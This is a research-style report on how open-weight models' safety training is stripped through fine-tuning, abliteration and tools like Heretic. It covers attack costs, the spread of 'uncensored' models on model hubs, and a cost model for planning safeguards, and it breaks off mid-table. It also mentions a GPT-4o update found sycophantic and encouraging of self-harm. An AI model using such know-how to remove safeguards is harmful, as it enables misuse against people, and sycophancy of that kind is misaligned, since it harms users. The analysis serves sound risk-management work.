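# Amortized tampering: how one successful attack on an open-weight model serves every later user

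## Open weights, safeguards and the claim that one attack is enough

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, and some also try to keep hazardous knowledge out of them. Tampering means changing a model's weights, or the internal activations they produce, so that these protections no longer work. Tampering is amortized when one person carries out the attack and many others use the result, much as accountants spread one large cost over many uses. The resources the attack required are then a poor measure of what later users need to misuse the model.

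### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is set by a number called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using example text until the network's output becomes useful. Anyone who has the weights and a program to run them has a working copy of the model.

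gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gives a sense of the proportions. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to keep a single chip busy for about 240 years. The outcome was 116.8 billion parameters in a file of 60.8 GiB, and the model runs on one chip with 80 GB of memory. All the expensive work is over by the time the file exists, and a stranger gets the benefit of it for the price of a download.

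Most open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense. Developers tend to publish the weights but not the training code and data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This makes little difference to tampering, because an attacker changes the weights.

Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can still patch the model, block a customer or withdraw the model entirely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively sycophantic and encouraging of self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the website Hugging Face more than three million times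 a month. OpenAI had acknowledged in the model card that once the weights are out, it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access.

Model weights can become public even when a developer restricts their release. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model case by case, and a week later someone leaked them online. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which describes the leak, adds that weights usually take up less than 256 GB, small enough to share without leaving a trace.

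A website can delete its copy of a model. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* likewise says that halting downloads slows the spread. Neither source expects deletion to affect copies that people have stored at home or uploaded elsewhere.

### Filters outside the model

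Companies that serve closed models also run separate programs to prevent misuse. One may check each request before the model receives it, another may check each answer before the user sees it, and a third may monitor accounts for patterns of abuse. These safeguards work because every request has to pass through the company's computers.

Someone who runs a model locally chooses which programs to run, so they can leave out the filter without attacking the model. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, users could remove the safety filter that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. The UK AI Security Institute still finds external safeguards worth releasing with a model, because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give other companies something to build into their products. But users who don't want these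 safeguards can remove them, and the only technical safeguards left against those users are the ones in the weights.

### Refusing and not knowing

Developers build two kinds of safeguard into a model's weights. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI, draws the underlying distinction between the dangerous knowledge a model has and its willingness to share it.

A model learns most of what it knows in the main phase of training, from trillions of words of text. The developer then trains it further on how to respond to people, which includes declining some requests. Training a model to refuse changes which requests it answers but leaves its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of such later training as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath.

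The alternative is to make sure the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. A developer can filter hazardous material out of the training text, or try to suppress the knowledge afterwards with techniques called unlearning. Developers can also combine this approach with refusal training, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The company reused filters from GPT-4o to screen out hazardous text, especially on biosecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that it also cut the weight of several biology datasets roughly in half.

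Each safeguard has its own form of tampering. Refusal removal makes a model use knowledge it already has to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Most "uncensored" models are made this way. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) defines the practice as removing the refusal behavior in the weights, as distinct from switching off external filters. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot in which testers sent harmful requests to 27 models. Full refusals made up 57% of responses across the whole sample, but the two models whose refusal behavior had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

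Capability restoration gives a model hazardous knowledge that the developer filtered from its training data or later removed through unlearning. If the developer filtered well, the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. To test how much that takes, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove dual-use biology, then tried to teach the filtered ones the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

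That is the best result of its kind in these sources, though it comes from small models and multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless stand-in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms. An attacker who can run the training for an hour can probably run it for a day. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good data on a truly hazardous subject would be harder to get than computing time.

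Unlearning is a much weaker safeguard. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, review the research in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) and conclude that current methods obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it. Some leading methods failed after further training on as few as ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject. So restoring a capability can take a little work or a lot, depending on whether the knowledge is hidden in the weights or was never there.

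Developers apparently can't also get durable refusals by filtering training data. When researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text, the resulting models were no harder to tamper with, and sometimes easier to trick with a clever prompt. O'Brien and colleagues guess that this is because a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact, whereas a general tendency to go along with requests depends on no particular document. Casper and colleagues see the same difference between knowledge and tendencies across the wider literature. They add that even for knowledge, the results depend heavily on how the filtering is done, since one study found the filtering in gpt-oss ineffective.

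Removing refusals and restoring missing knowledge therefore need separate treatment. An attacker who removes the refusals from a well-filtered model gets a model that complies with harmful requests but lacks the knowledge to fulfill them. Showing that refusals are easy to remove does not show that the missing knowledge is easy to restore.

### What people pass around

The most common way to tamper with a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a usually much smaller dataset. This produces a new set of weights. Companies fine-tune models every day for harmless reasons, such as making them better at legal drafting.

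It can also be an adapter, a small add-on file that holds only the weight changes. In an example from Hugging Face's *Quicktour*, the adapter for a small language model is about 6 MB, compared with about 700 MB for the full model. An adapter only works with the original model, as Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* notes, but the developer of an open-weight model has already published the original.

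Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision, so the model takes up less memory and runs on weaker hardware. Going from 32 bits per weight to 8 makes a model roughly four times smaller, according to Hugging Face's *Quantization concepts*, and going down to 4 bits halves it again. The model loses some accuracy, usually more at 4 bits than at 8. Although quantization removes no safeguards, it matters here because it lets a modified model run on an ordinary computer, and because someone other than the person who tampered with the model can compress it.

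A model hub is a site that hosts models for download. The best known is Hugging Face, which has over three million models, according to its *Hub documentation*. Others include Civitai and the registry of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Hubs carry both the developers' originals and altered versions. *Guardrails Under Test* describes models stripped of their safeguards as circulating in the same places as the originals, just as freely and conveniently.

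### The claim

An attacker who defeats a safeguard once produces a file, either a full set of altered weights or an adapter. Anyone can copy that file at almost no cost or download it from a hub, so later users don't need the first attacker's money or skill.

A little arithmetic makes the consequence plainer. Let *C* be what the first attacker spends, failed attempts included, let *N* be the number of people who later use the file, and let *d* be what each of them spends on finding, downloading and running it. Spread over all the later users, the cost per head is

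*C*/*N* + *d*.

If an attack costs $20,000 and serves 10,000 users (invented figures), it adds an average of two dollars per user. Later users don't pay even that, because the first attacker doesn't charge them. Each pays only *d*, whatever *C* was. Making the safeguard ten times as expensive to break may prevent or delay the first break, but once the file is out, the added expense doesn't stop anyone who has a copy.

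Closed models have a milder version of the same problem. People share jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, so later users don't have to invent their own. But the developer can study a shared jailbreak and patch a closed model for everyone at once, which isn't possible with copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Concordia AI and Z.AI write that once a maliciously fine-tuned version of a model exists, others can spread it further, so a single modification can let a compromised model reach many users. They also observe that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and re-release it for people who could never have done the work themselves. Their argument is based on how files spread and includes no count, but 10a Labs found thousands of modified models on Hugging Face alone.

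The reasoning seems sound, but it depends on three conditions that may not hold in a given case. The first attacker has to share the file or lose control of it. The altered model has to remain useful, and removing refusals can damage a model's performance. Later users also need a machine that can run it. An individual at home can easily run a compressed model of a few billion parameters, but not one as large as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion.

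The argument applies both to removing a model's refusals and to restoring hazardous knowledge, since either kind of altered model can be copied equally well. But 10a Labs counted the removal of refusals, and there is much less evidence that people are publishing language models with hazardous scientific knowledge put back in. This gap in the evidence is only limited reassurance, because Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

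If one attack can serve everyone, it is no longer obvious whom a safeguard has to stop. Should a developer plan for the budget of the typical misuser, or of the best-funded person who might publish a tampered model? And since most later users will download that model from a public site, how much would it help for hosting sites to remove it?

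## What one attack costs and which of its products can be reused

In the earlier arithmetic, *C* stood for what the first attacker spends and *d* for what each later user still pays. From here on they are *F*, the circumvention cost, and *v*. With *N* users, the average cost per user is again

*F*/*N* + *v*.

If each of them had to attack the model alone, each would pay

*F* + *v*.

Sharing therefore saves an average of *F*(1 − 1/*N*) per user. With a hundred users, that is 99% of *F*, so sharing saves nearly the whole cost of the attack even if the modified model isn't popular. The size of *F* matters much more than the number of users, and most published figures cover only part of *F*.

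### What the first attacker pays for

The first attacker pays for computing, data, skilled labor and failed attempts. Computing is the easiest to price, because anyone can rent chips by the hour. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the refusals from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in five minutes on one rented chip, for less than 50 cents. The 70-billion-parameter version took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. According to Volkov, this kind of job took hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

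Those prices don't include the cost of the data. Volkov fine-tuned the models on two existing collections of questions and answers, one with about 18,000 pairs and a better one with about 5,000. Someone starting from nothing would have to write or collect examples, though perhaps not many. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used 64 examples to make the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 comply with harmful requests, although restoring a capability takes far more data.

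Published costs rarely include labor. In early 2026 a newcomer to AI safety spent $650 on rented chips to alter the behavior of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, a very large model, and got it to answer harmful test questions in detail. The newcomer guessed that repeating the attack with the finished code would cost at most $150. By that estimate, most of the $650 went on working out the method. An AI coding agent did much of the programming but was slow to detect when it was wasting expensive chip time, so a person had to watch it. The $650 does not include this work. If an attack takes a skilled engineer a week, at an assumed $100 an hour, the labor costs $4,000, far more than the chips.

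Attackers should expect failed attempts because they have to find settings that remove a model's refusals without ruining the model. When Hossain and colleagues chose settings purely to maximize harmful answers, one attack cut the score of Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, from 59% to 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that damaged will comply with any request but be of little use. In their main comparison, they therefore counted only versions that had lost no more than a tenth of their original score, and they tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of an attack with a model. Under these conditions, at least one of the nine attacks worked on each of the 21 models.

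Forty runs at Volkov's price of less than 50 cents would cost less than $20, and forty runs of all nine attacks would cost less than $180. These figures are rough because the price comes from a different experiment and excludes the cost of testing each altered model. A real attacker would probably need fewer runs, since they can stop at the first version that works. Even with many failed attempts, the computing bill for removing refusals from a small model stays low.

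### What people report paying

By 2026 automated tools had taken over much of the skilled work of removing refusals. In May 2026 NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* quoted Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, as saying that this was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. Such a laptop can presumably handle only small models. The best-known tool, Heretic, needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes.

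The Financial Times tried Heretic that month in a joint investigation with Alice, published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, and the altered model answered questions the original had refused. This is better evidence than Schwartz's remark because a newspaper did the work. But Alice sells AI security and contributed to both stories, so they aren't independent assessments.

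Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, timed such tools more carefully, running them on data-center chips with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The quickest took about two minutes per model, and Heretic took between 30 and 110. The journalists were faster despite using ordinary equipment, perhaps because they let the tool try fewer settings or accepted a rougher result. Even 110 minutes on one rented chip would cost only a few dollars, so the discrepancy has little effect on *F*.

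Restoring filtered knowledge costs more than removing refusals. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built withstood 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. Those steps would cost about $200 for a model of 7 billion parameters, according to a rough public estimate from 2026. That is about 400 times what Volkov paid to remove the refusals from a model of similar size.

The estimate can be checked against the amount of computation required. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 12 billion billion operations. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need about nine hours, which costs less than $30 at $3 an hour. An attacker with slower chips or less efficient code could easily pay $200, but the true cost may well be lower.

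The $200 estimate covers only the computing for one serious attack, which the safeguard survived. Breaking the safeguard would take more training, better data or both, so $200 is not the full cost of circumventing filtered data.

### Nine cents per download

If an attacker needs 100 such attempts to restore the missing knowledge, at $200 each, *F* is $20,000. One of the most downloaded modified models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B without its refusals, has had about 216,000 downloads. With that figure as the number of users, the attack would cost about nine cents per user.

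This example is an illustration that combines figures from different models. The $200 is the cost of attacking a small research model with filtered training data. The download count is for a model about four times as large, whose producer removed refusals but restored no knowledge. The figure of 100 attempts is invented. Nobody is known to have carried out this attack at this price, but the example illustrates how a cost that would deter most individuals becomes small per user when many people share the result.

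Using Qwen3.5-27B as the example also makes the cost per download look unusually low. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. That is an average of about 3,700 downloads per model, which would put the same $20,000 at $5.40 per download.

Download counts also overstate the number of users in some ways, since one person may download a file several times or try a model once and delete it, and a company's servers may fetch a fresh copy whenever they restart. But the counts miss other users. 10a Labs found that people had repackaged each original modified model an average of 2.4 times, and downloads of those copies appear under other names. A single download can also serve all of a company's customers. Venice.ai, which commissioned a modified model from a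 well-known producer, sells access to uncensored models over the internet, one of them at 20 cents per million input tokens, so its customers don't download the models themselves.

Many users have no harmful plans and want a model that doesn't refuse so that they can use it for fiction, security research or private conversation. If only one download in a thousand went to somebody with harmful plans (another invented figure), there would be 216 such people and the attack would cost about $93 for each of them. That is a thousand times more than nine cents, but still less than half the price of a single attempt. So although *N* is very uncertain, sharing an attack would be cheaper per person than attacking alone even if the estimate of *N* were far off.

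### What an attacker can pass on

The arithmetic so far assumes that an attack produces one modified model. An attacker may have several things to share, and some would help more than others in attacking the next model a developer releases.

| Product | What the next person has to do | Help with a different base model |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of altered weights | Download and run the model | None |
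| Adapter | Add it to a copy of the original model | None |
| Training dataset | Fine-tune a model on it | Saves collecting the examples |
| Automated tool | Run it on a model | Saves most of the skilled labor, if the tool supports the model's design |

Full weights require the least work from later users, but the files are large. At 16 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 GB. Volkov's attacks produce adapters of less than 100 MB, which anyone can add to their own copy of Llama 3 to remove its safeguards immediately. An adapter that small is much easier to send to a friend or upload again after a website deletes it, but the user has to know how to combine it with the original model.

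Both products are tied to one base model. An adapter made for the small Llama 3 won't fit the large one, let alone a model from another company.

Because a dataset is only text, an attacker can use it to fine-tune almost any language model. The datasets Volkov used on Llama 3 came from his group's earlier attacks on Llama 2, so they were ready when Meta released the new model. His group kept them private, but other people publish theirs. 10a Labs found 178 datasets on Hugging Face for removing safeguards.

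Reusing a dataset saves a modest amount of work in refusal removal, because an attacker needs few examples. It could save far more in capability restoration. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good data on a hazardous subject is harder to get than computing time. If so, whoever assembles that data has done the hardest part of the attack for every filtered model. Filtering a new model more thoroughly would give little protection against someone who already had the data. None of the 178 datasets is known to contain such data.

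Attack tools reduce the skill that later users need. Before the tool Heretic appeared in late 2025, according to 10a Labs, a producer needed a working knowledge of how language models operate internally. With Heretic, one producer covered 72 families of base models in 79 days. Uploads of modified models across Hugging Face also rose steeply after it appeared. Heretic's users published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned models on data without refusals. Keen producers may simply prefer the better tool, but the difference is what one would expect if a second attack takes much less effort than the first.

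Tools may also shorten the time between a model's release and a successful attack on it. Volkov writes that it took 20 days in 2024 for someone to publish a good version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 without its refusals. Weidmann says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The two times aren't strictly comparable, because Volkov's is for a good public release and Weidmann's is for a finished attack, and Weidmann is describing his own software.

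Attackers can also reuse what they learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, where the provider's controls make the same search harder. An attack can then help people who never use the modified model.

A second layer of amortization follows. Let *T* be the cost of building a tool or dataset and *m* the cost of applying it to one base model. The first model costs *T* + *m* to attack and each later one costs only *m*. After *K* models with *N* users in total, the average cost per user is

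(*T* + *Km*)/*N* + *v*.

Suppose a tool takes $50,000 of work to build and $5 to run on each model (both figures are invented). Spread over the 3,500 models that Weidmann reports, the cost of building it is about $14 per model. Spread over 13 million downloads, the cost of building the tool and running it on all those models is about half a cent per download. The person who publishes a tool may therefore do more to lower the cost of misuse than any single producer of modified models.

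### Why the cost returns with each base model

Each new base model has new weights, and its safeguards are intact until someone attacks them. Last year's modified model still works, but it has only last year's capabilities. *F* therefore recurs with each base model, and producers can spread it only over the people who use its modified version before a better model replaces it.

A good tool reduces the recurring cost to *m*, but it may not work on the next model design. Young tried four tools on 16 models. Heretic ran on all 16, while the least flexible tool ran on only five because it depended on other software that has to support each type of model separately. The newcomer who altered Kimi K2.5 judged that even Heretic couldn't handle that model's unusual structure without substantial extra work. When a tool doesn't work on a new design, somebody has to pay for skilled labor again, so the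 cost of one attack doesn't reliably predict the cost of the next.

The word "amortized" can also overstate the saving because several producers can attack the same model. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers on Hugging Face, and many of them surely duplicate each other's work. If *M* people each spend *F* to break the same model, the average cost per user rises to *MF*/*N* + *v*. The attackers as a group then save less than the simple formula implies, but misuse is no harder, since a later user needs only one of the results.

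Sharing saves little money when the attack is cheap. Suppose that each user spends *v* = $20 even with a shared file. If removing the refusals costs *F* = $2.50, a person who attacks the model alone spends $22.50 and a person who downloads the result spends $20, a saving of 11%. If *F* is $20,000, the saving is 99.9%. So amortization matters least for the refusals of today's small models, which almost anyone could remove, and most for safeguards that are expensive to break. A developer who makes tampering more expensive also increases how much later users save by downloading the first attacker's file.

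All these comparisons assume that later users would otherwise have attacked the model themselves, but many wouldn't have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, even though doing so is easy by the standards of the field. These people would never have paid *F* + *v*, so the money saved is a poor measure of the effect of sharing. A ready-made file may save an expert $2.50 and ten minutes, but it also gives people who would never have opened a command line a model they would not otherwise have had.

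## How modified models spread on model hubs

A modified model must be easy to get and run before it helps people who would never attack a model themselves. Several people usually share the work of making it easy, often without knowing each other. A producer removes a model's refusals and uploads the new weights. A redistributor compresses them into a file that an ordinary computer can run. A registry such as Ollama's lets people install the file with one command, and programmers build applications that use the model.

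Venice.ai, for example, commissioned a modified version of Mistral AI's 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small from the creator of Dolphin, a well-known family of modified models. 10a Labs later found 73 versions on Hugging Face that redistributors had repackaged from the published weights. It also found 77 code projects on GitHub that used either this model or Venice's paid service.

### How 10a Labs counted

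The fullest account of this supply chain comes from 10a Labs, which searched Hugging Face for uploads published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 43 search terms that strongly suggest removed safeguards and 12 that do so only in context, including Chinese and Japanese equivalents. It also reviewed everything published by 15 known, prolific producers. The search found 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is a page on the hub that usually holds one model or dataset).

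10a Labs then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the candidates, and it rejected 30% as false hits, which left 12,360 repositories. Of these, 3,471 were "originals", meaning a producer's own upload of a modified model, and 8,164 were compressed copies. The rest were 547 merges, which blend a modified model with other models, and the 178 datasets for removing safeguards.

Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgment, so the error rate is unknown. Two other studies tested whether models with such labels behave as advertised. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) put 55 harmful questions to each of 84 models they had classed as uncensored. These models answered without a stock refusal 69% of the time, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 modified models, which complied with 80% of unsafe requests,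 and five unmodified ones, which complied with 19%. So the labels are a fair guide on average, though many "uncensored" models still refuse some requests.

### Many producers, few redistributors

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of the producers also repackaged models. Most producers (61%) published a single modified model, while the 22 busiest accounts made 31% of the original modified models.

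Redistribution is concentrated in far fewer accounts. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies: mradermacher with 2,905, Triangle104 with 936 and RichardErkhov with 364. The owner of the RichardErkhov account claims to be a member of "Team mradermacher", so the three accounts may represent only two independent operations.

Compressing a model is routine work, which helps explain how a few people can do most of it. mradermacher runs a partly automated operation and takes requests from the public, with about 3,000 discussions on its request page. RichardErkhov has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 6% of them uncensored. Redistributors who convert whatever is available can therefore spread modified models without seeking them out.

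More than half of the repositories Sokhansanj collected contain files in the GGUF format, which lets a computer hold part of a model in ordinary memory when the graphics card has too little, although the model then runs more slowly. Copies can also be easier to get than the developer's release, because some developers require users to log in before downloading a model from Hugging Face, and people who upload their own versions often don't.

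Compression doesn't seem to bring the refusals back. In tests by Lin and colleagues, compressed models answered 68% of the harmful questions, compared with 72% for the uncompressed versions. A redistributor can therefore pass on nearly the full effect of an attack without knowing how to carry one out.

The number of compressed copies per original varies widely around the average of 2.4. One producer, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, and other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of them. That is more than nine copies per original and 22% of all the compressed copies in the study. The average for all other producers is about 1.9, and many originals probably have no copies.

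These copies give users other places to download a model, and they remain available when the producer's own upload disappears. Their number is a poor measure of the number of attacks. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, excludes GGUF files and similar repackaged versions from its count of derived models because small, popular models attract so many of them.

It is less clear how many people download the compressed copies. In the part of his collection whose format he could determine, Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports a lower share of downloads, 4%, for Hugging Face as a whole, but the two studies classify models differently.

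The 10.1% is probably too low. In Sokhansanj's data, mradermacher, which mostly repackages other people's models, had 9.2 million downloads, or 21.5% of the total. Sokhansanj inferred compression from names and tags and treated models without such labels as uncompressed, so he probably misclassified some compressed files. His figures also exclude installs from Ollama's registry.

### What changed after Heretic

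Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. 10a Labs found no Heretic models from October 2025 and 132 from November, or 55.5% of that month's originals. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055 over the same period.

Heretic's users were also more likely to publish more than one model. About 49% of them stopped after one, compared with 69–75% of people who used fine-tuning.

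Heretic can't account for the whole increase, at least on the available labels. If it produced about 54% of the new originals, as 10a Labs found for early 2026, it made about 183 a month, which would explain at most about three-quarters of the rise of 249 a month. Other methods would account for the other 155 or so originals each month, well above the earlier average of 89 for all methods together.

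Some of those 155 may be Heretic models without a label. Across the whole study, 21% of originals have no information about how they were made, and another 17% list only the general technique. Heretic models may also be overrepresented, because many producers tag them with the word "heretic", which makes them easier to find than models with uninformative names.

New base models may also have contributed. Sokhansanj observed that uploads of modified models tended to jump after major releases. Growth slowed in the months before his data ended in September 2025, which he linked to a shortage of notable new models. Because of this slowdown, the jump two months later is less likely to be the continuation of an old trend. Heretic probably caused much of the increase, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the models released around the same time.

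### Applications and easy installation

The number of applications did not grow in step with the number of uploads. 10a Labs found 1,643 GitHub projects that use, recommend or default to a modified model, mostly chatbots and other general tools. People created about 30 such projects a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, several months before Heretic existed.

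10a Labs attributes it to Ollama, which had by then become a convenient way to install models. The instructions for 43% of the projects mention Ollama, while only 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. Models from the Dolphin family are used in 499 projects, or 30%, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the family's place in Ollama's registry. Only 109 projects use huihui-ai's models, despite the huge number of copies on Hugging Face.

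On this account, a programmer chooses whatever installs with one command and has little use for yet another upload. That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly timing. AI coding assistants also improved greatly in 2025, which made applications of every kind easier to build. Ollama is popular with people who run ordinary models too, so its name in a project's instructions is weak evidence about modified models in particular. Comparing these applications with ones built on ordinary models would help separate the explanations.

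The ranking also depends on how popularity is measured. GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. The projects that use huihui-ai's models have 4,264 stars in total, more than a third of the stars for all 1,643 projects and more than any other group of projects whose model 10a Labs could identify. Easy installation may better explain how many projects people build with a model than which projects attract attention.

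### Why the counts differ

Several other people have counted modified models on Hugging Face, with quite different results. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories by searching for words such as "uncensored". Lin and colleagues found 11,598 by tracing how models and datasets are related. NPR reported more than 6,000 models altered by abliteration, which edits a model's weights to suppress its internal signal for refusing. The latest press count, in Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), is slightly higher.

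| Source | Date of count | What was counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, including compressed copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that match keywords, including compressed copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Modified models, with originals and compressed copies separate | 3,471 and 8,164 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
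| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic | Over 6,500 |

Compressed copies account for much of the difference. They make up about three-quarters of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues found, so the number of separate attacks is far smaller. Repackaged versions may also be included in the figure that Heretic's creator, Weidmann, gave in The Irish Times in May. He spoke of more than 3,500 models, while the 10a Labs data imply roughly 800 Heretic originals by early March 2026, though producers kept making models between the two dates.

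The studies also differ in which models they count. Lin and colleagues include any model without proper safeguards, whether or not somebody removed them. The most downloaded "uncensored" model in their collection, with about 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral AI itself released without moderation. Seven models that Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI published themselves account for about 40% of all downloads in the collection, and those downloads don't measure tampering.

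Sokhansanj searched for "roleplay" and "unlock" as well as more obvious terms, so he probably counted some models whose makers never meant to remove safeguards. He filtered out other types of AI model but did not check each repository for evidence of tampering. A similar keyword search by 10a Labs had a false-hit rate of 30%, which suggests that his total is somewhat too high.

Keyword searches can also miss models. Lin and colleagues cite ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, whose description doesn't mention that it lacks safeguards but lists a training dataset known to contain harmful material. They built a graph linking each model to its parent models and datasets, labeled a small part of it by hand, and trained a neural network to infer the remaining labels from the connections. This method classified about 99% of the labeled models correctly, compared with 74% for keywords alone. But they gathered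 most of their candidates through keyword searches, so they could still have missed models with innocuous names.

NPR counted only models made by abliteration. That count rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026, but some of the growth must come from producers who switched from fine-tuning to abliteration. In July 2025, abliteration accounted for only 548 of the models that Lin and colleagues found. The total supply of modified models has therefore probably grown more slowly than NPR's count.

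All five counts leave out private repositories and files that people send each other directly. They also cover only Hugging Face, although Lin and colleagues checked five other hubs for their models. They found 3,826, or 33%, on at least one of them, including 2,473 on OpenCSG and 1,670 on the Chinese hub ModelScope. Sokhansanj had played down ModelScope because the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there, but evidently many are available anyway. Lin and colleagues searched for the same author and model names, so they would have missed any renamed copies.

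### How many users each attacker serves

In Sokhansanj's data, modified models from 1,303 accounts had 43.1 million downloads, an average of about 33,000 per account. If only one download in a hundred represents a separate person, each account would still have served about 330 people on average. Many of these accounts belong to redistributors who did not attack any model themselves, so the number of users per attacker would be higher.

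The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented and may be too high or too low. *The ATOM Report* warns that bots and automated software tests inflate download counts, especially for small models, and most modified models are small. Download counts still agree well with the other available measures of use, so they are more reliable for comparing accounts than for estimating how many people use a model.

The five most downloaded accounts received 60.6% of downloads, and the top 20 received 85.8%. The summary of Sokhansanj's article attributes over 60% of downloads to the top 5% of providers, and 10a Labs cites an earlier version as attributing 60% of the models to the top 5% of producers. But the article's detailed results refer to five accounts. Five percent of the 1,303 accounts would be 65, and the top 20 alone received far more than 60% of downloads.

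The most downloaded account, mradermacher, and several others in the top 20 specialize in compressing models that someone else modified, so it does not follow that five attackers supply most users. The attacks themselves come from more than a thousand producers, which is few compared with the number of users but too many for the supply to depend on one skilled person.

Modified models do not make up a large share of downloads either. Sokhansanj compares their 43.1 million downloads with the 38.4 million of a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

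The evidence from hubs supports the claim that one published attack can serve hundreds or thousands of people. It doesn't show what share of attackers publish their results, because modified models that are kept private don't appear on hubs.

Lin and colleagues found 413 models whose descriptions advertise offensive cybersecurity, which is the closest these counts come to evidence of added capability. Companies such as WhiteRabbitNeo have published models tailored to this work, so some of the 413 may have gained skills as well as lost refusals. But none of these studies identifies a published model with restored knowledge that the developer had filtered out.

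## Whose budget counts when results are shared

About a thousand producers supply modified models to far more users, so a developer deciding how strong to make a safeguard can ignore most people's budgets. The richest attacker's budget may not be the right one to plan for either, because one success serves other users only if the attacker shares the result, and the richest attacker may never do so.

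### One large budget instead of many small ones

An attacker's budget, *B*, is the most they can and will spend on tampering. If nobody shares results, an attacker can misuse the model only if *B* is at least *F*, the circumvention cost. The risk then depends on how many attackers have budgets that large, and every increase in *F* excludes a few more of them.

If attackers share, the safeguard fails for everyone as soon as

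max *B* ≥ *F*,

where the maximum covers only publishing attackers, meaning those who share the modified model or from whom it leaks. The number of attackers with smaller budgets no longer matters.

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model (all figures in this example are invented). 900 can spend $100, 90 can spend $5,000, nine can spend $100,000 and one can spend $5 million. All of them can afford to run a modified model once they have it. The table shows how many obtain a modified model.

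| Circumvention cost | Nobody shares | Everyone shares | Everyone but the richest shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
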